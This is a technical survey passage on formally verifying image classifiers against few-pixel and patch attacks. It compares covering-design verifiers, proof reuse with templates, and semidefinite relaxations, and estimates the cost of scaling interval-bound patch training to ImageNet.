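The sharp drop for ablation on MNIST follows from its formula. Levine and Feizi obtained a median guarantee of eight pixels with a model that keeps 45 of the 784 pixels. A certificate for this model requires 71% of the votes when four pixels are changed and about 95% when ten are changed.

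On CIFAR-10, ablation does better mainly because its network classifies far more unmodified images correctly. With ten changed pixels (k = 10), IBP certified 69% of the images it classified correctly and ablation certified 57%. However, the two methods may count changed pixels differently. Levine and Feizi count a colour pixel once, however many of its channels change. The IBP formula sums individual weights, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe it as limited to single-channel images. If the CIFAR-10 experiments used the formula as written, the result for k = 10 covers changes to ten colour values, enough to change only three whole pixels.

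### Covering designs

For networks whose bounds are too loose for one pass over all the sets, verifiers divide the work. If a prediction is safe when all the pixels in a large set vary freely, it is also safe for every smaller set inside it. A covering design is a collection of large sets, called blocks, that together contain every set of k pixels. For example, seven pixels have 21 pairs, but these seven blocks contain them all:

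{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}.

Seven successful proofs therefore replace 21. Larger blocks reduce the number of proofs but make each one harder. When a proof fails, the verifier splits the block into smaller ones that still cover all its sets of k pixels. If the proof still fails for a block of k pixels, the verifier calls an exact solver.

An early verifier of this kind, Calzone, often exceeded its five-hour limit on five-pixel attacks because its coverings were far from optimal. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoVerD, which uses very small coverings from finite geometry. These exist only for particular numbers of points, so CoVerD takes one with more points than the image has pixels, randomly selects one point for each pixel and deletes the others from every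 block. In the example above, keeping only points 3, 5, 6 and 7 leaves the six pairs of those points and an empty block. The resulting blocks vary in size, but a formula gives the mean and variance of their sizes, so CoVerD can compare coverings without constructing them.

In one run on an MNIST image with k = 4, CoVerD compared a covering of 137,561 blocks averaging 41 pixels with one of 292,561 blocks averaging 34. It chose the one with more blocks because proofs succeeded for 94% of sampled sets of 34 pixels but only 66% of sets of 41. It split the blocks that failed and attempted 659,326 proofs in all, about one for every 24,000 sets of four pixels. The analysis took 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs. On robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It also proved some images robust to six-pixel changes within 42 minutes.

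CoVerD lets every pixel in a block change at once, although the attacker can change only k of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added their tighter bound, which respects this limit and so makes larger blocks provable. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, the change made it 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast. (Fischer and colleagues instead reuse parts of proofs between pixel sets.)

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He et al., 2026) no longer requires a block to contain all the changed pixels. Each subproblem covers the attacks in which at least l of the k changed pixels lie in a set S. The bound adds the l largest contributions from S to the k − l largest from the remaining pixels. With k = 5 on MNIST, one subproblem can cover every attack that changes a particular pixel and any four others. If all 784 such proofs succeed, they cover the 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels. If the proof for one pixel fails,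 FocusBranch fixes a second pixel as well, and it can skip any second pixel whose own proof has already succeeded. It can also split S with a covering design, and it samples subproblems beforehand to estimate which starting point will be fastest.

The experiments cover 13 networks. A case is a network and an image for which no successful five-pixel attack was known. The next table shows how many cases each verifier proved robust to five-pixel changes on MNIST and the similar Fashion-MNIST, with a limit of 30 minutes per case.

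| Networks | Cases | CoVerD | CoVerD with the tighter bound | FocusBranch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 740 | 100 | 375 | 641 |
| Fully connected | 421 | 1 | 179 | 367 |
| Convolutional | 319 | 99 | 196 | 274 |

On convolutional networks, FocusBranch usually starts from the same kind of subproblem as CoVerD. Deng and colleagues attribute FocusBranch's advantage on these networks to processing many subproblems at once on the GPU. With six changed pixels, FocusBranch proved 367 of 646 cases. On CIFAR-10, they tested only three changed pixels on ten images, and FocusBranch proved four of the five cases.

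The cases exclude images with known attacks, so these percentages are not certified accuracies. On one fully connected MNIST network, FocusBranch proved 52 of 100 images robust to five-pixel changes and attacks were known for 43, so between 52 and 57 of the images are robust. On every MNIST network tested at five pixels, at most 79 of 100 images can be robust, so no verifier could certify more. The fully connected network that Chiang and colleagues trained on the simple first-layer bound had a certified accuracy of 86.8% against ten changed pixels.

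## Reusing one proof for many placements

The exhaustive certificate runs the whole network once for every placement, although neighbouring placements share most of their pixels. Fischer and colleagues avoid some of this work by sharing proofs. Their method propagates each placement's bounds to an inner layer and checks whether they lie inside a larger box, called a template. Every point in the template has already been proved to lead to the right class, so if the bounds lie inside it, the remaining layers do not have to run.

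One template can cover several placements, as in the following small network. The image has four pixels, all with value 0.5, and the patch is one pixel wide. The hidden units are h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + 2, and the margin is h₁ + h₂ − 2. If every pixel may change by up to 0.2, both units range over [1.2, 2.8]. The margin is then at least 0.4, so this box can serve as a template. A patch on any one pixel changes each unit by at most 0.5, which keeps both within [1.5, 2.5]. All four placements therefore fit inside the template at the hidden layer, even though a patched pixel ranges over [0, 1] at the input and the 0.2 changes cover only [0.3, 0.7].

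This happens often in real networks. Fischer and colleagues took an MNIST network with five layers of 100 units and images that they could certify against changes of 0.1 to every pixel. The intervals for randomly placed 2×2 patches lay inside the intervals for the 0.1 changes in 61% of cases at the first layer and 83% at the fifth. The researchers suggest that the share rises because intervals widen with depth, which makes it easier for one to contain another, and because networks map similar images to increasingly similar values.

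### Making a template and testing against it

Fischer and colleagues used plain intervals for the five-layer network above. Their other experiments use DeepZ, a verifier that propagates zonotopes instead of boxes. A zonotope describes each unit as a centre plus multiples of variables that range over [−1, 1]. Several units can share a variable, so DeepZ keeps track of some of the cancellation that intervals miss. To make a template at layer k, Fischer and colleagues proceed as follows:

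1. Use binary search to find the largest ε for which DeepZ can certify the image against changes of up to ε to every pixel.
2. Take the zonotope that this proof reaches at layer k and enclose it in the smallest possible box.
3. Run the remaining layers on the box. It is larger than the zonotope, so this proof may fail. A second binary search finds the largest factor by which they can scale the box and still complete the proof.

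The first search may miss the largest ε because DeepZ sometimes fails on a small region and succeeds on a larger one. This can make the template less useful, but it is still valid.

Testing a placement against the template takes little computation. For each unit at layer k, the verifier checks that the placement's lower bound is at least the template's and its upper bound is at most the template's. If any unit fails this check, the placement does not match.

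For any patched image z with this placement, the values at layer k lie within the placement's bounds. After a match, those values also lie in the template, where every point leads to the true class, so reusing the proof is sound. This holds however the template was found, as long as a proof covers it.

If there is no match, the verifier continues from layer k as usual, so it still proves every placement it could prove before. Sharing proofs speeds up the check but does not raise certified accuracy. Fischer and colleagues note that templates proved with a more precise verifier could certify additional placements, but they leave this to future work.

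### When reuse saves time

Let N be the number of placements and g the time needed to make the templates. For one placement, let a be the time for the first k layers, c the time for the inclusion test and b the time for the remaining layers. If a share ρ of placements finds a match, the expected time for an image is

g + N(a + c + (1 − ρ)b),

compared with N(a + b) without templates. Reuse therefore saves time when

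ρb > g/N + c.

Choosing a later layer k raises ρ because matches are more common there, but it lowers b because fewer layers remain to be skipped. Using more templates also raises ρ, but it increases g and c.

In timings on an MNIST network with seven layers of 200 units and a template at layer 2, the first two layers take about a third of the ordinary verification time. Making the template and running the inclusion tests each add about 3%. Reuse therefore saves time when more than about 8% of placements match.

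### Results for 2×2 patches

Fischer and colleagues trained their networks with Chiang and colleagues' method, using every patch placement for MNIST and ten random placements per image for CIFAR-10. They then verified the first 100 test images of each dataset. The table shows results for the networks with seven layers of 200 units and one template per image.

| Template at layer | MNIST, placements matched | MNIST, seconds per image | CIFAR-10, placements matched | CIFAR-10, seconds per image |
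|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.10 | – | 3.27 |
| 1 | 18.6% | 1.94 | 0.1% | 2.98 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 1.15 | 27.1% | 2.53 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 1.22 | 33.7% | 2.32 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 1.41 | 34.4% | 2.47 |
| 7 | 95.7% | – | 34.3% | – |

On MNIST, layer 2 was the best place for a single template, even though layer 3 gave more matches. Match rates are much lower on CIFAR-10, mainly because DeepZ could prove only 42.2% of the placements there, compared with 97.0% on MNIST. Placements that the network gets wrong can never match, because a match is a proof.

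Some of the time saved on CIFAR-10 seems to have a cause other than proof reuse. With a template at layer 1, only 0.1% of placements matched, so by the formula the run should have been slightly slower, but the measured time was 9% shorter.

Fischer and colleagues then placed templates at layers 2 and 3 together, so that a placement that fails at layer 2 gets another chance.

| Network | Certified accuracy | Placements proved | Placements matched | Seconds without templates | Seconds with templates |
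|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 × 200 units | 81% | 97.0% | 94.1% | 2.10 | 1.10 |
| MNIST, 9 × 500 units | 66% | 95.3% | 93.0% | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 200 units | 29% | 42.2% | 33.7% | 3.28 | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 × 500 units | 28% | 46.2% | 34.2% | 5.48 | 4.48 |

The speed-up is about 2 times on MNIST and 1.2 to 1.3 times on CIFAR-10. For 3×3 patches, it is about 1.6 times on MNIST and 1.3 times on CIFAR-10. The paper's conclusion gives speed-ups of two to three times, but the highest figure, 2.9, comes from a test with small rotations and changes of contrast and brightness.

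Using more templates did not save time. Four templates per MNIST image, each made from changes to one quarter of the image, raised the match rate from 94.1% to 95.0% but increased the time from 1.11 to 3.49 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds without any template.

These timings all cover every placement, although an image loses its certificate as soon as one proof fails. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, 71 of the 100 images had no certificate, and the proof failed for about 81% of their placements on average. Stopping at the first failure would probably have saved more time on this network than the templates did.

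### Convolutional layers

The networks in these tests were fully connected. Fischer and colleagues expect fewer early matches in convolutional networks, where each unit takes input only from nearby units in the previous layer. In the early layers, the changes used to build a template may therefore not spread far enough to cover the effect of a patch.

A template made from changes to every pixel reaches all the units, but its intervals may be too narrow. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that all weights in the first layer have the same size w and that the template changes each pixel by 0.1. A 2×2 patch on a greyscale image can shift a unit by at most 4w. In a fully connected layer on MNIST, the template allows a shift of 784 × 0.1 × w, or about 78w, which is more than enough. In a convolutional layer with 3×3 windows, it allows only 0.9w, so a patch inside the window can easily push the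 unit out of its interval. Real weights are unequal, which probably explains why most placements failed to match at layer 1 even in the fully connected networks.

Each successive convolutional layer takes input from a larger part of the image, so the template's many small changes add up while the patch stays the same size. Matches therefore become more likely at deeper layers, but a match there saves less computation.

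Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, tested both kinds of network. They wanted to reuse proofs after a developer compresses a network, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits. Their tool, FANC, makes templates on the original network, adjusts them to the compressed network and proves them again on that network. All the networks were trained with the patch method of Chiang and colleagues. The table gives the results for 2×2 patches after compression to 16-bit floating-point weights. The speed-ups exclude the time taken to make the templates.

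| Network | Placements matched | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99% | 2.25 |
| MNIST, two convolutional layers | 71% | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 88% | 1.64 |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 59% | 1.41 |

Convolutional layers made matches less common, but more than half of the placements still matched at layer 3. The speed-up for the convolutional networks was a factor of 1.2 to 1.25, including the time to make the templates and to verify both versions of the network.

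Heavier compression can remove the speedup. On the fully connected MNIST network, FANC was 2.8 times as fast as ordinary verification with 40% of the weights removed. It was only 1.09 times as fast with 70% removed, and slightly slower with 80% removed.

### Why some networks do not allow reuse

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied how the training method affects reuse. For each dataset, they trained six networks with seven layers of 200 units, one with each method: standard training, PGD adversarial training, SABR, the patch training of Chiang and colleagues, TAPS (which combines IBP with PGD) and CURE (which targets several kinds of perturbation at once).

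Their explanation is based on whether the ReLU units are stable. A unit is stable for a given placement if its interval before the ReLU does not cross zero. The ReLU then either passes every value through or sets every value to zero. If the interval does cross zero, the unit is unstable and the verifier has to approximate, which loosens the bounds in later layers.

A template that covers several placements must contain the intervals of each one. If a unit is unstable for any placement, its interval crosses zero, so the template's interval for that unit crosses zero too. Suppose a layer has 200 units, and each of 20 placements makes ten of them unstable, with no overlap. Each placement leaves 95% of the units stable, but a template for all 20 has no stable units, and a proof that starts from it will probably fail.

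Das and colleagues measure this by the share of a layer's neurons that are jointly stable, meaning stable for at least a fraction p of the placements. At p = 100%, this is the share of neurons that a template for all placements can keep stable. If the share drops steeply as p rises, different placements make different neurons unstable, and a template can cover only some of the placements.

For 2×2 patches, joint stability and match rates were both generally lower in early layers and higher in later ones. The exceptions were the CIFAR-10 networks with standard or PGD training, whose early layers had high joint stability but very few matching placements. Joint stability is therefore necessary for widespread reuse but not sufficient. For example, a unit that ranges over [1, 2] for one placement and [5, 6] for another is stable for both, but a template for both must cover [1, 6].

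The patch results otherwise resembled those for scattered pixels, where networks with certified training generally had more matches than those with standard or PGD training. The best layer varied between methods. For scattered pixels on MNIST, about 80% of cases matched at layer 2 of the TAPS network, compared with fewer than 60% in the patch-trained network.

### Choosing templates automatically

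No fixed choice of layer suits every network, so Das and colleagues built FastCert, which makes the choice separately for each image. At each layer it tries one, two and four templates on a sample of 200 cases and estimates the match rate. It keeps a layer only if the rate exceeds the break-even point from the running-time formula. If no layer passes, it verifies without templates.

FastCert was tested only on scattered pixels, with the large pixel sets that Calzone and CoVerD generate from covering designs. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as reuse with the earlier fixed choice of one template at layers 2 and 3. On a PGD-trained MNIST network, templates at those layers matched 0.5% of cases and slowed verification by about a tenth. FastCert found layers where 89% of cases matched, and made verification 1.17 times as fast as without templates.

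Templates sped up verification most for patch-trained networks. For the larger fully connected one, verification was 2.10 times as fast with templates as without on MNIST, and 1.86 times as fast on CIFAR-10. For the convolutional ones, the speed-up was at most 8%.

These gains may not carry over to patches. The sample of 200 is negligible among the 75,000 cases per image in this experiment, but it is more than a quarter of the 729 placements of a 2×2 patch on an MNIST digit. Choosing the layers once per network would make more sense for patches.

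### Intervals and zonotopes on patch-trained networks

The same experiment tests whether DeepZ, a more elaborate verifier, can prove more about patch-trained networks than plain intervals can. Das and colleagues ran both methods on the pixel sets from Calzone. The table gives the percentage of sets each method verified.

| Training | MNIST, zonotopes | MNIST, intervals | CIFAR-10, zonotopes | CIFAR-10, intervals |
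|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, medium network | 92.4 | 94.6 | 97.6 | 98.9 |
| Patch, large network | 88.4 | 92.8 | 95.2 | 97.7 |
| Patch, convolutional network | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 96.8 |
| PGD | 92.6 | 86.7 | 58.1 | 14.4 |
| Standard | 96.5 | 89.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 |

Zonotopes proved far more than intervals on the CIFAR-10 networks without certified training, but intervals did at least as well on every patch-trained network. Zhang and colleagues had found the same kind of reversal with CROWN on an IBP-trained network.

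Zonotopes can do worse than intervals because of how they handle an unstable ReLU. If the input x ranges over [−1, 1], DeepZ bounds the output between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, which preserves its dependence on x but allows values down to −0.5. The interval rule drops that dependence but gives [0, 1], the exact output range for that unit. Patch training lowers a loss computed with the interval rule, so it favours weights for which dropping the dependence matters little.

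The test covers only scattered pixels in ten images per network, and DeepZ is not the most precise verifier available. Still, the test gives little reason to expect zonotopes to raise the certified accuracy of patch-trained networks.

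## Treating the patch position as a variable in one optimisation

Sharing proofs reduces the computation needed to check each placement, but the verifier still has to process every one. Nakagawa and colleagues instead pose a single optimisation problem in which the patch's position and content are both variables. For one patch, the computation needed to enumerate placements grows linearly with the number of possible locations, not exponentially, as they claim when motivating their approach. It grows much faster than linearly only when the attacker has several patches.

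They also call their method the first formal verification framework specialised for patch attacks. However, Guo and colleagues had already made the patch position a variable in OccRob. They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even if the patch has a single colour.

### The attack as a choice of groups

Let m be the number of non-overlapping square groups in Nakagawa and colleagues' partition of the image. For each group g, a binary variable G_g is 1 if the attacker changes the group and 0 otherwise. If x_g stands for the group's original pixels and x′_g for the altered ones, the constraint set consists of all valid images x′ with

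‖x′_g − x_g‖ ≤ εG_g for every group g, and G₁ + … + G_m = k.

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker picks k groups and can change each by up to ε. A chosen group may keep its original values, so a guarantee for k groups also holds for fewer groups.

The solver minimises the margin against one wrong class over all choices of x′ and G. If the minimum is positive, no attack in the set produces that class. An exact version also needs a binary variable for each ReLU to record whether it passes its input through or outputs zero. The time needed to solve this mixed-integer program grows rapidly with network size, so Nakagawa and colleagues keep the group variables and relax the ReLUs.

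### Semidefinite relaxation

The relaxation comes from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. A ReLU with input a and output z satisfies three conditions, which together are equivalent to z = max(0, a):

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0.

The last condition contains products of variables, which make the problem hard. The relaxation gives each product its own variable and arranges these variables in a table. The constant 1, each pixel and each unit have their own row and column. All the conditions are then linear in the table's entries.

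In a real run of the network, each entry equals the value of its row times the value of its column. Requiring this would make the problem as hard as before, so the relaxation requires only that the table be positive semidefinite, meaning that its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors. Each pixel and unit becomes a vector instead of a number, and its value is the vector's component in one fixed direction. Every real run still satisfies the conditions, so the smallest margin in the relaxed problem is a valid lower bound on the smallest real margin. The relaxed problem is convex, so a standard solver can find its optimum.

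The table links units that intervals treat as independent. For x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], the sum ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a true maximum of 2. Intervals give an upper bound of 4, and a linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU separately between straight lines, gives 3. The semidefinite relaxation gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

This precision takes a lot of computation. Raghunathan and colleagues tested a four-layer MNIST network trained against PGD, with changes of up to 0.1 to every pixel. The attack caused errors on 9% of images, and the semidefinite relaxation proved that the error could not exceed 18%. The linear relaxation certified no images. The semidefinite problem took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear one took about five minutes.

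Nakagawa and colleagues add the group variables to this relaxation, which gives a mixed-integer semidefinite program (MISDP). The program does not fully enforce the choice of groups, although they describe it as an exact model of the attack. For a pixel in an unattacked group, it fixes the pixel's value but not the table entry for the pixel's square, which only has to be consistent with the pixel's interval. That interval must allow for an attack because any group might be chosen. For example, if an unattacked pixel x has value 0.5 and interval [0.4, 0.6], and a unit computes ReLU(x − 0.5), the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows values up to 0.05. The proofs are still valid, but the bounds are looser than the attack requires.

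### Three ways to remove the group variables

Because of the group variables, the solver must still search through combinations. Nakagawa and colleagues remove these variables by replacing the constraint set with one of three larger convex sets.

| Relaxation | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Full-group | ‖x′_g − x_g‖ ≤ ε for every group g |
| L2-norm | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ kε |
| Group-lasso | the sum of ‖x′_g − x_g‖ over all groups is at most kε |

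Each set contains the original set of images the attacker can produce. In any such image, no group has changed by more than ε, so the image is in the full-group set. At most k groups have changed, so their changes add up to at most kε, and the image is also in the group-lasso set. By the triangle inequality, the norm of the total change is at most the sum of the norms for the groups, so the L2-norm set contains the whole group-lasso set, including this image.

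The earlier four-pixel example, with x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) and margin x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, shows how much the sets differ. Let the groups be {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, with k = 1 and ε = 0.5. The attacker's strongest option is to change both pixels of one group by about 0.35, which lowers the margin from 1.4 to 0.69. The group-lasso set gives the same minimum. The L2-norm set lets all four pixels change by 0.25, which lowers the margin to 0.40. The full-group set allows the worst change in both groups at once, which lowers the margin to −0.01, so this relaxation cannot certify the prediction.

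Nakagawa and colleagues note that the full-group set has no fixed relation to the other two in general. But when k = 1, the group-lasso set lies inside the L2-norm set, which lies inside the full-group set. The group-lasso set is then the convex hull of the attack, apart from the limits on pixel values.

For larger k, the L2-norm and group-lasso sets are bigger than they need to be. The squared norms of separate groups add up, so a radius of √k·ε is enough for the L2-norm set. At k = 10, this would be about 3.2ε instead of 10ε. The group-lasso set lets a single group use the entire budget of kε. Imposing the full-group constraint as well would prevent this without reintroducing binary variables.

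### Tightness and running time

Nakagawa and colleagues compared the relaxations with the MISDP on MNIST digits shrunk to 5×5 pixels, using groups of four pixels and k = 1. The networks had two hidden layers of 5 to 20 units and classified 44% to 53% of images correctly. The objective is the wrong class's score minus the true class's. The table shows its increase, averaged over 50 test images.

| Relaxation | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.0001 |
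|---|---|---|
| Full-group | 92.82% | 1.07% |
| L2-norm | 20.76% | 0.19% |
| Group-lasso | 0.34% | 0.00% |

The order matches the nesting of the sets. The percentages measure only the effect of removing the group variables, because the MISDP already includes the semidefinite relaxation of the ReLUs. The group-lasso bound is therefore close to the MISDP bound, but it could still be far from the true margin.

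The MISDP took 6.6 seconds on the smallest network and 115.8 seconds on the largest. The relaxations took between 0.03 and 0.16 seconds, always less than 3% of the MISDP's time.

Enumerating the groups would probably have been almost as fast as the relaxations. A 5×5 image does not divide evenly into 2×2 squares, and Nakagawa and colleagues put all the leftover pixels into one group, so the image has only five groups, four with four pixels and one with nine. Fixing the attacked group in advance leaves an ordinary semidefinite problem with a table of the same size as in the relaxations. Solving all five problems, at about 0.08 seconds each, would take about 0.4 seconds on the largest network and give the same optimum as the MISDP. The reported speed-up is mainly due to how slow the mixed-integer solver is.

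Solving a single problem is an advantage when k is large. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten of the 196 groups in an MNIST digit, but the group-lasso problem stays the same size for every k.

### Verification rates and what the baselines had to prove

Nakagawa and colleagues also tested full-size MNIST digits with k = 1. The smaller network had two hidden layers of 20 units and the larger one three layers of 100. The table gives the percentage of 100 test images that each method verified. MILP is an exact mixed-integer solver with a time limit, and CROWN is the bounding method mentioned earlier. (A third baseline, CROWN-IBP, did worse than MILP on the smaller network and verified nothing on the larger one.)

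| Network | ε | Full-group | L2-norm | Group-lasso | MILP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, standard training | 0.02 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 80 | 79 |
| Smaller, PGD training | 0.10 | 70 | 70 | 91 | 70 | 47 |
| Larger, standard training | 0.02 | 59 | 59 | 69 | 84 | 84 |
| Larger, PGD training | 0.30 | 21 | 69 | 69 | 0 | 4 |

The paper's headline result is 91% for group-lasso, against at most 70% for earlier methods. But the baseline figures seem to come from tests against a much stronger attacker. Nakagawa and colleagues say they followed the evaluation in *SoK* (2020), a survey and benchmark of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li. The benchmark's results page, *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, lists verification rates for attackers who can change every pixel by up to ε. Eleven of the twelve baseline figures match that page exactly, and the twelfth differs by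 one point.

An attacker who changes all 784 pixels by ε changes the image by 28ε in Euclidean norm, whereas the group attacker at k = 1 is limited to ε. The benchmark also requires a proof against all nine wrong classes, while Nakagawa and colleagues count an image as verified if it is safe from one specified class. On the benchmark's smaller PGD-trained network, an attack left 71% of the images correctly classified, so no valid method could have verified 91% on that task.

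On the larger network with standard training, the baselines reached 84% on the harder task, where all pixels can change by ε, while group-lasso reached 69% on the easier task, the group attack. Every image that is safe in the first case is also safe in the second. If both papers used the same network, group-lasso therefore failed to certify some images that an older method had already proved safe against the stronger attack.

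A further problem is that the last row's baseline figures match the benchmark's results for a network trained and tested at ε = 0.1. At 0.3, the benchmark lists 0% for CROWN, not the row's 4%. The exact solver scores 0% because it reached its 60-second limit on every image at both radii. The benchmark's two semidefinite verifiers also reached the limit on every network, even one with 50 units. Nakagawa and colleagues report no running times for their own method on full-size digits.

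They argue that group-lasso is particularly useful for difficult images. The images that only group-lasso verified had an average margin of 1.69, compared with 10.94 for those all methods verified. The difference in attackers could also explain this, since a stronger attacker defeats the images with small margins first.

A fair baseline would run IBP or CROWN once for each of the 196 groups, but the paper does not include this baseline. The nearest published figure is from Chiang and colleagues, who certified 91.5% for 2×2 patches against all nine wrong classes. They trained their networks for certification, whereas Nakagawa and colleagues aim to verify networks trained in other ways.

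### Patches that straddle groups

With k = 1, the attacker must stay inside one group of the fixed partition. Most placements of a 2×2 patch on an MNIST digit cross a group boundary, with 364 touching two groups and 169 touching four.

A square patch no wider than a group can touch at most four groups, because it crosses at most one vertical and one horizontal boundary between them. A guarantee for k = 4 therefore covers every position, as long as ε is large enough to allow the change in each group. The tests with k = 10 also cover every position, but only for small changes. On the smaller network, group-lasso verified 83% of images after standard training and 80% after PGD training.

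Setting k = 4 makes the attacker stronger than necessary. The attacker can choose any four groups in the image, which gives nearly 60 million combinations, and change up to 16 pixels, whereas a 2×2 patch changes only four adjacent pixels.

The relaxed sets can cover all patch positions with a smaller budget than the 4ε used at k = 4. If a patch causes a total change of norm c, the norms of the changes in the four groups it touches add up to at most 2c. A group-lasso budget of 2ε is therefore enough for every patch with a total change of up to ε. The L2-norm relaxation does not use the groups, so its certificates at k = 1 cover such a patch in any position. On the larger PGD-trained network, both relaxations verified 69% of images, and the L2-norm result is the stronger guarantee.

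Overlapping groups would also solve the problem, because each placement could be its own group. Two papers on attacks use them. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) gives each group its own copy of the altered pixels, which multiplies the required memory by the number of groups. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) uses a binary mask to select groups that may overlap. A verifier for 2×2 patches on MNIST would need 729 groups instead of 196, but k = 1 would then describe the positions of a single patch exactly.

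### How much each pixel may change

A patch can normally have any content, so each of its pixels may change by as much as 1. If a white patch covers a group of four black background pixels in an MNIST digit, the change has norm √4 = 2. The tests on full-size digits used values of ε from 0.02 to 0.30. At 0.02, the attacker can change one pixel by about 5 of 255 grey levels, or all four by half as much. Even at 0.30, the attacker can change all four by only 0.15. The verification rates therefore apply to faint local changes and cannot be compared with certified accuracy for patches.

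The group-lasso budget must be 4 to cover arbitrary patch content at every position, because a patch that touches four groups can change one pixel by 1 in each. The largest budget tested was 1, with k = 10 and ε = 0.10.

Larger images and networks would add to the difficulty. Nakagawa and colleagues tested only fully connected networks and left faster solvers to future work. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) that the relaxation of a deep network can lose strict feasibility, meaning that no solution satisfies all the inequalities with room to spare. Standard solvers rely on such a solution existing.

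The L2-norm relaxation is more likely to scale because it is an ordinary Euclidean ball, for which faster methods exist. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) combines semidefinite relaxation with fast bound propagation and handles networks with 65,000 units. But the ball becomes very large for real patches. A 5×5 colour patch can change 75 values by 1 each, so the radius must be √75, or about 8.7. On CIFAR-10, a ball of that size lets every value in the image change by about 40/255 at once, five times the larger radius in the IBP tests described earlier.

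## Why interval training against patches has stayed on small images

The published results of IBP training against patches are for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are at most 32 pixels wide. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the defence, in its current form, was "unlikely to scale to ImageNet". No later paper appears to report such training on ImageNet, or even on Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are 64×64 pixels. The traffic-sign proofs described earlier came from OccRob's exact solver.

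Datasets of larger images have more possible patch placements and more classes, and they require deeper networks, whose interval bounds are looser. Some of these obstacles are much easier to overcome than others.

### More placements

A larger image has more possible patch placements, and each interval bound takes longer to compute. If the patch grows with the image, doubling its width and height multiplies the work per image by about 16.

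| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 32×32 | 64×64 | 224×224 |
| Patch | 5×5 | 10×10 | 32×32 |
| Share of the image covered | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Placements | 784 | 3,025 | 37,249 |
| Placements × pixels, relative to CIFAR-10 | 1 | 15 | 2,328 |
| Classes | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |

An ImageNet image has about 47.5 times as many patch placements as a CIFAR-10 image and 49 times as many pixels, so all-patch training with comparable layers takes about 2,300 times as much work per image. ImageNet also has 1.28 million training images, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10. The small four-layer network needed 74.4 GPU-hours for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches. At the same speed, one pass through ImageNet would take about 22,000 GPU-hours, or two and a half years on one GPU, and 80 passes would take about 200 years.

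Sampling patch placements avoids most of this computation. The network with 17 million parameters took 9.4 hours to train on ten random 5×5 placements per image. Scaling that time by the number of pixels and training images gives about 75 hours for 200 passes through Tiny ImageNet, and about 200 GPU-days for 80 passes through ImageNet. These estimates are for a 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018, and a well-equipped research group could run either training job.

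Sampling patch placements during training would cover a much smaller share of them on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Over the whole of training, a given placement has a 92% chance of being drawn for a given CIFAR-10 image, but only a 2% chance for an ImageNet image. The lower coverage may not matter much, because moving a patch by one pixel changes a large photograph much less than a small one.

The final check has to cover every placement, which means about 1.9 billion boxes for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, nearly twice as many as the sampled training run would propagate. Larger boxes could reduce the number. A 38×38 square contains every 32×32 patch that starts in a 7×7 block of neighbouring positions, so 784 such squares cover all 37,249 placements. But each box then has 41% more free pixels, which lowers certified accuracy.

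The number of placements therefore rules out all-patch training on ImageNet, but it doesn't rule out training on random patches.

### More classes

Guided-patch training draws one patch placement per class, so on ImageNet it would propagate up to 1,000 boxes per image, more than all-patch training propagates for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10. The U-net would also have to predict a margin for every placement and class, which is about 37 million numbers per image, compared with 7,840 on CIFAR-10. Stored as 32-bit values, these predictions would take up 149 megabytes per image, or 19 gigabytes for a batch of 128.

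A modified version could sample patch placements only for the few wrong classes with the highest scores. Random-patch training avoids the problem, and on CIFAR-10 it did about as well as guided training.

More classes also make the training loss looser. The all-patch loss can exceed the loss at the worst placement by at most 2.2 with ten classes and at most 6.9 with 1,000. Random-patch training can have the same gap between its loss and the loss at the worst sampled placement, but the limit is lower when the sample contains fewer placements than there are wrong classes.

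### Full-range intervals in deep networks

The pixel intervals under a patch are 127.5 times as wide as those for changes of up to ±1/255. Enlarging the patch along with the image creates a further difficulty in convolutional networks. After L layers of 3×3 windows that move one pixel at a time, a unit's receptive field is 2L + 1 pixels wide. Some units therefore have receptive fields entirely inside the patch for the first two layers if the patch is 5×5, and for the first 15 if it is 32×32. Layers that shrink the image reduce the number of layers affected.

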